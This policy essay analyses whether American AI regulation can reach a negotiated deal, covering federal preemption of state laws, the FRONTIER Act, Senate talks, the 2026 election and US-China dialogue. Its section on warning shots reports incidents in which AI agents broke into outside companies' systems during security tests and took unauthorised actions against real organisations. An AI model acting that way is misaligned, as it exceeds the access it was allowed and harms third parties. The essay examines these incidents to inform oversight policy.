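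## Are the opponents in AI policy in a stalemate that both want to end?

Opponents who fail to persuade each other can still make a deal, and there is an obvious one in American AI policy. The strict-rules coalition wants federal safety duties for developers of the most capable models, and the light-rules coalition wants federal law to preempt state rules so that companies do not face different ones in every state. Congress ended the dispute over chemicals in 2016 with a similar trade. By early December 2026 it had not made such a trade for AI, although members of both parties had spent six months on versions of one.

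### From a moratorium to a trade

At first the light-rules coalition tried to get preemption while giving up very little. In 2025 its allies in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency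 Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) contested each move, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

Federal pressure may have worked in some states. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its act with one that relies on notices to the public, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah the White House called a frontier AI bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate. But Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The governors of Connecticut and Illinois signed AI laws despite the pressure. Threats from Washington can make one legislature back down, but companies can't be sure the next one will.

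Only a federal law could give them that, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Republicans had to offer Democrats something. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, included a form of this trade in her bill. Her office's summary lists protocols for catastrophic risk and regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security, along with preemption of state rules on the same subject.

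In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that this preemption would have covered the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

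Much of the strict-rules coalition rejected these terms. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would set a federal maximum instead of a minimum that states could exceed. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) defended the plan by comparing it to the Clean Air Act. State attorneys general could receive the companies' confidential reports and help enforce the law, so protection would not depend entirely on the federal government.

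Obernolte and Trahan rewrote their proposal and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override state rules only on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, and incident reporting. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, then endorsed the bill. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan attributes the endorsement to the narrower preemption, so this looks more like successful bargaining than a change of belief. ARI welcomed the changes but objected that the preemption now had no end date. It would also take effect immediately, while the market for private auditors would take years to develop.

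The sponsors published their draft six weeks before the public learned, in mid-July, that AI agents had broken into outside systems. The incident therefore did not prompt the sponsors' bargain, although it probably made other members of Congress more interested in the bargain.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to give an independent verification organisation access to their records at any time. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that involves certain kinds of weapon, crime or loss of control and causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property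 damage.

The secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. This would move part of the decision about safety from the company to a public authority, a major change by the test that separated the EU's rules from the American state laws. The power would be narrow because it would cover only emergencies.

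In September a group of senators discussed a similar exchange. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted to place a duty of care on developers, in a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes the duty as a requirement to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and says the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

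These talks lost momentum quickly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described public objections from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the elections.

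Anthropic, one of the companies between the two coalitions, gave members of Congress its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft, like the FRONTIER Act, includes safety plans, incident reports and reviews by outside evaluators. The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft the government could not halt a model on its own authority.

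| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | The commerce secretary, whose order the developer could then challenge | States could add no duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reporting |
| Senate talks, September | The government, though the company could go to federal court | Federal law would override state AI laws |
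| Anthropic's draft, autumn | A federal judge, at the request of the Commerce Department | Federal law would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Whether an official can issue an order or must apply to a court matters most when time is short. An official who can act before going to court may stop a dangerous model hours earlier, but may also stop the model of a company the president dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers that second possibility a serious danger and wants the government to prove its case to a judge every time, with a faster procedure for emergencies. Many people in the light-rules coalition may therefore object less to a safety power than to the official who would hold it, and a bill's drafters can address that objection.

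### What each side dislikes, and what it can get alone

| Participants | What they find intolerable | What they can get without a deal | What they need a deal for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-rules coalition | Companies still decide whether their own models are safe | State laws, congressional hearings, gains at later elections | Federal duties while Trump can veto bills |
| Light-rules coalition | States keep passing different AI laws | A presidential veto, lawsuits, federal pressure on states | A law that overrides state rules |
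| Companies in between | Rivals may take risks that careful companies avoid | Voluntary commitments | Duties that bind their rivals too |

Complying with state laws is part of what the status quo costs the light-rules coalition. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep for this purpose. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 new laws in 2025. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

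The laws on frontier models are a smaller burden so far, because New York and Illinois largely copied California. A company's main worry is presumably what the next legislature will do. Zartman allows that a stalemate can hurt because of what people expect, but expected harm is easier to ignore than a building ban or a dry canal.

The strict-rules coalition also fears the future more than the present, but its members disagree about how much the lack of a federal law hurts them. Privacy and consumer protection groups often do well in the states and may lose protections under a federal law. Groups concerned with an AI catastrophe have more to gain from one, because a state cannot easily control a model that a company trains elsewhere and uses internally.

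Both sides can keep fighting in several ways. Supporters of strict rules can pass another law in a friendly state, and opponents can challenge it in federal court or ask the president to threaten the state's funding. Both can also spend money on elections and advertising. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts to press Trahan on preemption, and a new group called Irreplaceable started a campaign calling for a halt to frontier development, at a cost of at least $1 million. Companies can usually spend more than campaigners, but they have to work against public opinion. In a September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

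### The nine prescriptions applied

Sabatier and Weible's advice on negotiated agreements comes mostly from disputes in which the parties meet in one room for months. Congress works differently, so some of the nine conditions need interpretation before they can be applied to it.

1. **A hurting stalemate: partly met.** Both coalitions dislike the status quo, and neither has won in Congress. Yet each still sees a way to do better, through the states or through the veto. Companies can also go on building and selling models while they wait, which the lot owners at Lake Tahoe could not do with their houses.
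2. **Broad composition: partly met.** Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and campaign groups influenced its revision. State legislators, who would lose power under it, had to write letters from outside. Trump can veto the result, but he did not sponsor it. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, criticise an earlier failure of this kind. In 2023 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine private forums at which, they argue, technology executives had extraordinary access.
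3. **Neutral leadership: not met.** Legislators with positions of their own run all the talks. Like Lautenberg and Vitter, the senators who began the chemicals deal, Obernolte and Trahan come from opposing parties and were willing to trade. No one has played the part that William Morgan played at Tahoe.
4. **A consensus rule: partly met.** The Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto both force a majority to seek wider support. But neither gives a veto to the states, the safety groups or the trade associations, any of which could continue the fight elsewhere.
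5. **Shared funding: not met.** Congress pays for its own work, so the condition hardly applies to the talks. It matters more for the audits that would follow, because companies would choose and pay their auditors. Fiefia and his colleagues in Utah are looking for ways to prevent this conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act would have a congressional watchdog report every year on how independent the verifiers are.
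6. **Duration and commitment: partly met.** Obernolte and Trahan worked together for months, while the Senate talks went from optimism to deadlock in less than three weeks. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start the formal process again.
7. **Empirical content: mostly met.** Researchers can help to establish what a model can do, whether an audit would detect a danger and what differing state laws cost. Schruers says that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit measures, a question on which experts from both sides could work. They can't settle how much power a government should have over private companies.
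8. **Trust: mostly not met.** The state legislators warned Congress that the technology industry would "weaponize" preemption in court. The Cato Institute expects presidents to abuse emergency powers, and cites the White House's recent treatment of Anthropic. There are exceptions. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, and Public Knowledge's endorsement followed a promise that the bill's sponsors kept.
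9. **Few alternative venues: not met.** Fifty state legislatures, the federal courts, several agencies and the annual defence bill are all available, and the next presidential election is less than two years away.

None of the nine conditions is fully met, but a deal is still possible. The negotiations over the chemicals law had no neutral leader either, and the opponents had plenty of other venues. AI companies may also move towards a deal as waiting grows more expensive, but the chemical industry took seven years to do so, and AI technology could change a lot in that time.

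### What the November election changed

In the elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That answer doesn't distinguish voters thinking of electricity bills from those thinking of dangerous models. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House.

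From January, Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in either chamber. How far a bill can get depends on how many Republicans support it. This table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat votes against the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| Overcome a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
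| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Supporters of stricter AI rules seem able to win over four Republican senators. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, says Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn have pressed for action. He thinks overriding a presidential veto would be very hard at the present level of concern. The Cato Institute, which wants few rules, also expects a veto to stop any heavy regulation.

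Both coalitions therefore expect Trump to use his veto. In the earlier bargaining example, a new venue made agreement impossible when each side was confident of winning there. The expected veto should not have this effect, because it weakens the strict-rules coalition without giving either side a false idea of what the other can do.

### Two readings of the result

Some people think the election made a deal likelier because the light-rules coalition now has to bargain. A veto can block a federal law, but preemption requires passing one, and Democrats control both chambers of Congress. Meanwhile, Democratic governors and legislatures can add state laws, which gives the coalition a reason not to wait. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Nat Purser, a policy director at a group that supports compulsory audits,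 said the new Congress had "real dealmaking potential", partly because of the pressure from the states.

Some light-rules positions are consistent with this. The Cato Institute still prefers broad preemption but would accept a narrow version covering AI development, which it considers better than the status quo. It also approves of the clear threshold for catastrophe in Anthropic's draft. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

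The election may instead have made a deal less likely, because the strict-rules coalition can wait for better terms. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably use the party's own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. On 19 November Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law that protected people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

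A floor would remove most of what the industry hoped to gain. If federal law required an annual audit, New York could still require one every six months under the revised bill, which the July bill would have prevented. Companies would again have to follow the strictest state. They would still benefit from the end of weaker state rules, and a good federal law might persuade some legislatures to stop adding their own. But these gains are probably not worth new federal duties and fines of up to $1 million a day, especially to companies that expect Trump to veto the bill.

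Other Democrats want much more than Trahan does. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Such bills will not survive a veto, but they may make her terms look moderate. They could also make it harder for Democratic leaders to accept a narrow compromise.

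The early evidence suggests that the election has delayed a deal. Trahan raised her demands 16 days after the vote, and lawmakers still disagreed about preemption in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a public discussion on 1 December with Schruers, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who directs EPIC. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

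However, a party normally demands more after its position improves. The useful comparison is with the terms it would finally accept, which nobody has had to reveal yet. The strict-rules coalition's advantage is also smaller than the seat totals suggest, since it still needs either Trump's signature or 42 Republicans across the two chambers.

Whether a group should reject a compromise and wait depends partly on how fast AI develops. Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 30 points, a compromise in 2027 at 60, and the full federal law it wants at 100. If it waits, it expects an even chance of getting the full law in 2029, under a new president, and otherwise keeps the state laws. Waiting is worth 65 points, so the group turns down the compromise. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the AI models whose regulation matters most will arrive before 2029, while only the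 state laws are in force. Waiting is then worth 58 points, and the group should accept. In this example, accepting is better whenever that chance is above one in seven.

The people who expect the fastest progress should therefore be the most willing to compromise, if the compromise is worth much to them. Wiblin thinks AI companies could fully automate their research as soon as 2027, so he has little reason to wait. But he thinks rules weak enough to win a veto-proof majority might not be especially useful, and he wants California to act in the meantime. To him, a deal that restricted California could be worse than no deal. He expects a stronger federal law to pass only after another incident at least as shocking as those of July.

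Waiting is also risky for the light-rules coalition. Trump loses his veto when his term ends in January 2029, a date known in advance, as the expiry of PacifiCorp's dam licence was. His successor may not use the veto in the same way. Companies that want a lasting federal standard may get better terms before the presidential campaign than after it.

A smaller agreement seems more likely than the full trade in 2027. Wiblin sees possible supermajorities for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and "kill switches", meaning a company's technical ability to shut its systems down. Congress could add such measures to a defence or spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto. Republican and Democratic leaders were already doing this in November with restrictions on chip exports. Under the framework, most of the measures Wiblin lists would be secondary changes, because companies would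 still decide whether their models were safe enough.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China face an even clearer choice between a deal and continued competition in AI. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November.

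Zartman designed his theory for conflicts between parties like these, but they show little sign of being in a hurting stalemate. Trump regards the AI industry as vital to global competition and resists anything that could hinder it. Neither government appears to have given up on improving its position by continuing to compete. A mutual fear of losing control of AI could create the same pressure to negotiate, as the fear of catastrophe did in South Africa, but only if each government feared losing control more than falling behind.

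Some of the other conditions are easier to meet with only two parties. Each can refuse to sign, so the talks have a consensus rule, and each pays its own costs. An incident channel also deals mainly with facts. But the talks have no mediator, and the companies that build the models are not parties to them, though any limits would apply to their work.

Trust between the United States and China is very low. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing the weights of American models, the numerical values a company must protect to keep a model to itself. By May 2026 the American government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Congress was preparing tighter restrictions in November. Wiblin believes that stricter controls would strengthen the American position in any future treaty talks. They would make continued rivalry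 worse for China, but they might also confirm a Chinese belief that the United States only wants to hold China back. American pressure seems to have hardened Iran's leaders in a similar way during the hostage crisis.

No higher authority could enforce an agreement between the United States and China. The government could take a developer to court for breaking the FRONTIER Act, but neither country accepts a court that could order it to stop training a model. An agreement would last only while each government preferred keeping it to breaking it, and each would need a way to detect cheating by the other. A channel for reporting incidents is therefore much easier to agree on than a limit on development. A government loses little by answering a call about an accident, but it could fall years behind if it kept to a limit that the other secretly broke.

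## Can learning and negotiation do the work of a warning shot?

In July 2026 AI policy got something close to the warning shot many people had expected it to need. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into at least two outside companies during a security test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breaches within about two weeks (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions that models had taken against real people and organisations during its own tests, and attributed them to a few connected behaviours. OpenAI called its incidents a "warning shot" (MLex, 2026).

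Under the framework's definitions, these were internal events, which count against the light-rules coalition because its policy was in force in Washington. The actions of companies and governments before and after July give some idea of how much a shock of this size can change.

### What the incidents changed

A measure that followed the incidents may have had little to do with them. If work on it began before them, the incidents may have sped it up or only coincided with it. The third column of this table is a judgement based on dates and drafts.

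| Response | Under way before the incidents? | Probable effect of the incidents | Does it bind the companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training | No, though it had a policy on when to pause | Caused it | No |
| Staff letter, 28 July | Probably, since Anthropic had made a similar call in June | Sped it up or added signatures | No |
| Federal reviews before release, 4 August | Yes, Trump ordered them on 2 June | Mostly coincided | No |
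| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, 9 September | Yes, since February 2025 | May have eased the last steps | SB 813 is voluntary, and AB 1405 sets rules for auditors |
| White House accord, 29 September | No known draft, but similar pledges date from 2023 | Probably caused it | No |

The clearest effect is the pause in model training, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The company's safety policy already included a promise to stop development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, until it could build better controls. Several outside experts thought the incident had crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by late July, so the promise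 may not have been the reason for the pause. The pause was OpenAI's own decision, so the company could also decide to end it.

The staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatories from the leading AI companies. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories had the incident in mind. One from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown that alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, needed more resources than the company's staff had thought.

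But Anthropic had already published research in June arguing that the world lacked such tools, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the letter as building directly on that work. Neither Nolan nor Zvi says when drafting began. A week is very little time for senior staff at rival companies to agree on careful wording, so the organisers had probably started earlier. Zvi quotes a rough count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. If the incident had been the main motive, the share might have been highest at OpenAI, where it happened. This is weak evidence, because colleagues' signatures and a chief executive's support can also persuade people to sign.

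The federal reviews were mostly not a response to the incidents, although they look like one. On 4 August companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. On 2 June Trump had ordered officials to create the framework by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The lawyers Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, called the order a "notable shift" for an administration that had preferred an almost hands-off approach.

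Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* attributes the shift to new models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Officials had therefore reacted to what the models could do before the public learned of any break-in. OpenAI's July incident may still have influenced one detail of the framework. While the government reviews a model, its developer must reportedly limit its own employees' access to it, and the models involved in the incident included an unreleased one that OpenAI used internally. The administration did not publish the framework, so outsiders cannot compare earlier and later drafts to check for this influence.

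The record in California is much fuller. Legislators introduced SB 813 (FastDemocracy) and AB 1405 (California Legislature, 2025) on 21 February 2025. The state Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, and an Assembly committee examined it on 1 July, almost three weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. Governor Newsom signed both bills on 9 September. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

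The bills also show learning from opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for the July hearing, lists earlier bills, including SB 53, that required an audit in one version but not in a later one. Business groups had objected to AB 1405 on the grounds that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without common standards or enough resources. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit an AI system and how, which SB 813 tried to supply. The objectors still did not change sides. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless amended, arguing in part that no seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

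The incidents did not turn SB 813 into a compulsory scheme. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the signed law as a "voluntary flexible framework" that carries out a recommendation of the governor's expert panel. McNerney, the bill's author, cited that week's AI news when he welcomed the signature, so he at least found it useful. The incidents may have mattered more for AB 1405, which had to become law for SB 813 to take effect. In early July, AB 1405 was still on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, a list of bills with significant costs, many of which fail there.

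The accord is the government measure most likely to have been caused by the incidents. Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four commitments: internal controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to supervise both. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems, as happened in July.

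President Biden had already obtained voluntary safety pledges from similar companies in 2023, so the form of the accord was not new. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord's text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

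More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, no new American law allowed a public authority to stop a dangerous model. The measure most attributable to the incidents was one that companies could abandon without penalty.

### Three views of what a shock is for

On one view, only a shock can change the policy core, and the July incidents were too small. Wiblin believes that those incidents and the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The possible larger shocks he lists include an AI attack that interrupts services ordinary people use, one that disables critical infrastructure, and a pandemic that AI helps to cause. Lawmakers have so far tried to interfere with AI companies as little as possible, which has kept the rules narrow. Wiblin thinks that after a severe incident, an angry public might want interference for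 its own sake, and this restraint would disappear.

The reaction to the July incidents partly fits the framework's account of an internal shock. People who already worried about AI became more convinced. Zvi, for example, had thought it premature to force companies to slow down, but after the incident he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt and solve its alignment problems. There is less evidence of doubt in the dominant coalition. Some Republicans in Congress joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, according to the AP, but Trump continued to encourage the industry to police itself.

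The weakness of this view is that its supporters can call any shock too small if little follows from it. The 1999 hypothesis was only that a shock is necessary for major policy change, so the weak response to July does not contradict it. Only a major change without a shock would. The EU's rules on the most capable models come closest to such a change, but a supporter of the old hypothesis can treat the launch of ChatGPT as the shock.

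A more hopeful view is that learning and negotiation can be enough on their own, as they largely were at Lake Tahoe and in the reform of American chemicals law. The best evidence for this view in AI comes from people who changed position before July. In 2024 Anthropic expected independent testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought industry and government would need years of trials to design it. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that regulators should treat AI models like aircraft and block or reverse the release of those that fail safety standards. He now wanted a public authority to make the final decision, and who makes that decision is a policy core question. The reason he gave was that once-abstract risks had become clear.

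Trump's June order is the other example, because it followed new information about what models could do. But neither case shows that learning is enough for major policy change. Amodei's company was already one of the closest to the strict-rules coalition, and his essay is not a law. The order changed what the government did, but only by asking companies to cooperate. Under the framework's definitions, the response to Claude Mythos is better described as learning than as a reaction to a shock, because the model brought new information rather than a crisis or failure. The distinction is narrow, though, and a critic could still call it a shock.

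The facts best fit an intermediate view, in which learning and negotiation determine what a shock achieves. Sabatier and Weible hint at this view when they discuss leadership as a resource. Drawing on other research, they write that shocks make a political system receptive to change, but that skilful entrepreneurs must bring the change about. These are people who put time and reputation into a proposal and look for the moment to pass it.

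Wiblin argues that someone has to draft good laws before a large incident. Afterwards, many legislators who know little about AI will join the discussion, politicians will need a message as simple as "ban superintelligence", and few people will have time to think about definitions. Agreements between rivals take even longer to prepare than bills. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that there will always be better AI to study in another year, so people could use that as a reason to wait indefinitely. If companies and governments start to coordinate on slowing AI development only at the critical moment, they will be too late.

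California and the White House illustrate the difference preparation makes. In California, the governor's panel had reported, legislators had spent more than a year on the two bills, and critics had found weak points. Seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the state had a permanent law and an agency responsible for it. The White House produced a one-page promise in ten weeks, and the companies were still agreeing on dates in December. The review by Pierce and his co-authors is at least consistent with this view, because it recorded several routes to more than half of the policy changes it covered.

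Preparation did not make California's law stronger, though, and may have kept it weak. Politicians in a hurry tend to use the text they already have, and SB 813 was written when compulsory audits had repeatedly failed. People who want a stronger law after the next incident would therefore need a strong bill ready, even if it cannot pass today. The same campaigners may find it hard to also negotiate a compromise that can pass, because a bill that frightens the other side makes it less willing to trust them.

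Having a bill ready is not enough either. Congress had the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the incident did not settle the dispute over preemption, and the bill had not passed by December.

### The objection that there is no time

Sabatier and Weible expected learning to take ten years or more. Measures of AI capability, such as METR's time horizon, have recently doubled within months. If such a measure doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in one year, about 500-fold in three and about a billionfold in ten. No trend is likely to last that long, but growth at this rate makes a decade of patient argument sound useless to people who expect fast progress.

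The state AI laws have taken one to three years, much faster than the framework would predict, and SB 813 took less than 19 months from introduction to signature. Lawmakers could move quickly because they did not have to wait for the strict-rules and light-rules coalitions to agree. The objection is still strong against any plan that depends on their agreement, since eight weeks of discussion in the 2023 experiment barely changed either side's estimate of the danger.

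Even a year or two may be too slow if the law then takes effect late. Illinois's governor signed the audit requirement in July 2026, but it doesn't take effect until 2028. A capability that doubled every four months would grow more than 20-fold in that time. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by writing a procedure into law instead of a fixed list of tests. For example, the version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee examined in July would have required the state to review its auditing standards at least once a year.

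The federal reviews went from order to agreement in nine weeks, but the agreement is not public. Nolan reports that the definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk" were still unclear to a person familiar with the White House briefing. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public.

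Waiting for a shock does not solve the problem of speed, since nobody can choose when it comes. If there is a one-in-four chance each year of an incident large enough to move Congress, the chance that none happens in three years is about 42%. The first large incident might also be a catastrophe. For people who fear fast AI progress, this is the best reason to use learning and negotiation now, even if they think a shock would work better.

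### The objection that the results stay shallow

Settlements reached without a shock may stay voluntary or narrow, as when SB 53 lost its compulsory audit and New York's bill lost its ban on releasing unsafe models. Their wording may also be vague, as in the staff letter, which asked for time to address "emerging risks." Nate Soares, who leads an institute that considers AI likely to destroy humanity, complained that the phrase could refer either to today's break-ins or to machines replacing people. Zvi agreed that it was as ambiguous as possible but thought this was right, because it allowed more people to sign. The letter gathered 1,224 names, but the signatories can still disagree later about what they asked for.

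The comparison with July weakens the objection, because the measures that followed a real shock were voluntary too. So far, how shallow an AI policy is has not depended on whether an incident came first. The EU's rules are the deepest, and work on them began before ChatGPT.

A second reply is that narrow measures create what a deeper law would need. Once California has registered auditors and published standards, business groups can no longer argue that the profession does not exist. Illinois will need such auditors in 2028. Similarly, some companies published safety plans voluntarily before California, New York and Illinois required large developers to do so.

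Voluntary measures can also replace binding ones. Trump's accord came three years after Biden's pledges, and the companies were still only making promises. Politicians who oppose a law can cite the accord as proof that a law is unnecessary. Companies may also find it legally risky to promise each other more. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A real agreement to slow down would therefore probably need government protection, which helps explain why the staff addressed their letter to Washington.

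Some critics of the federal reviews fear that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. If that happened, the scheme would move part of the decision about safety away from the companies without a vote in Congress. This could become a major change, judged by who decides whether a model may be released, although the people who agreed to it described it as minor.

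### What would tell the three views apart

The American states offer the most useful comparison because the July incidents affected all of them at once, when they were at different stages of legislating. A researcher could list the states that had a bill on independent audits or stronger powers pending on 1 July 2026 and record which states adopted such laws by the end of 2027. She would also need to know how often similar bills passed in the two years before.

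- If bills passed more often after July, but only in states that already had them, preparation probably decided what the shock achieved.
- If states without bills caught up just as quickly, the shock itself did most of the work.
- If pending bills passed no more often than before, the incidents probably just coincided with laws that learning and negotiation were already producing.

Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. States with pending bills also have more legislators who care about AI, so the earlier rate matters. The November 2026 elections came less than four months after the incidents and brought in new governors, so the researcher should count laws adopted before and after January 2027 separately. She should also separate laws that give a public authority the final decision from those that require another report. Otherwise, the comparison would not show whether the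 policy core had changed.

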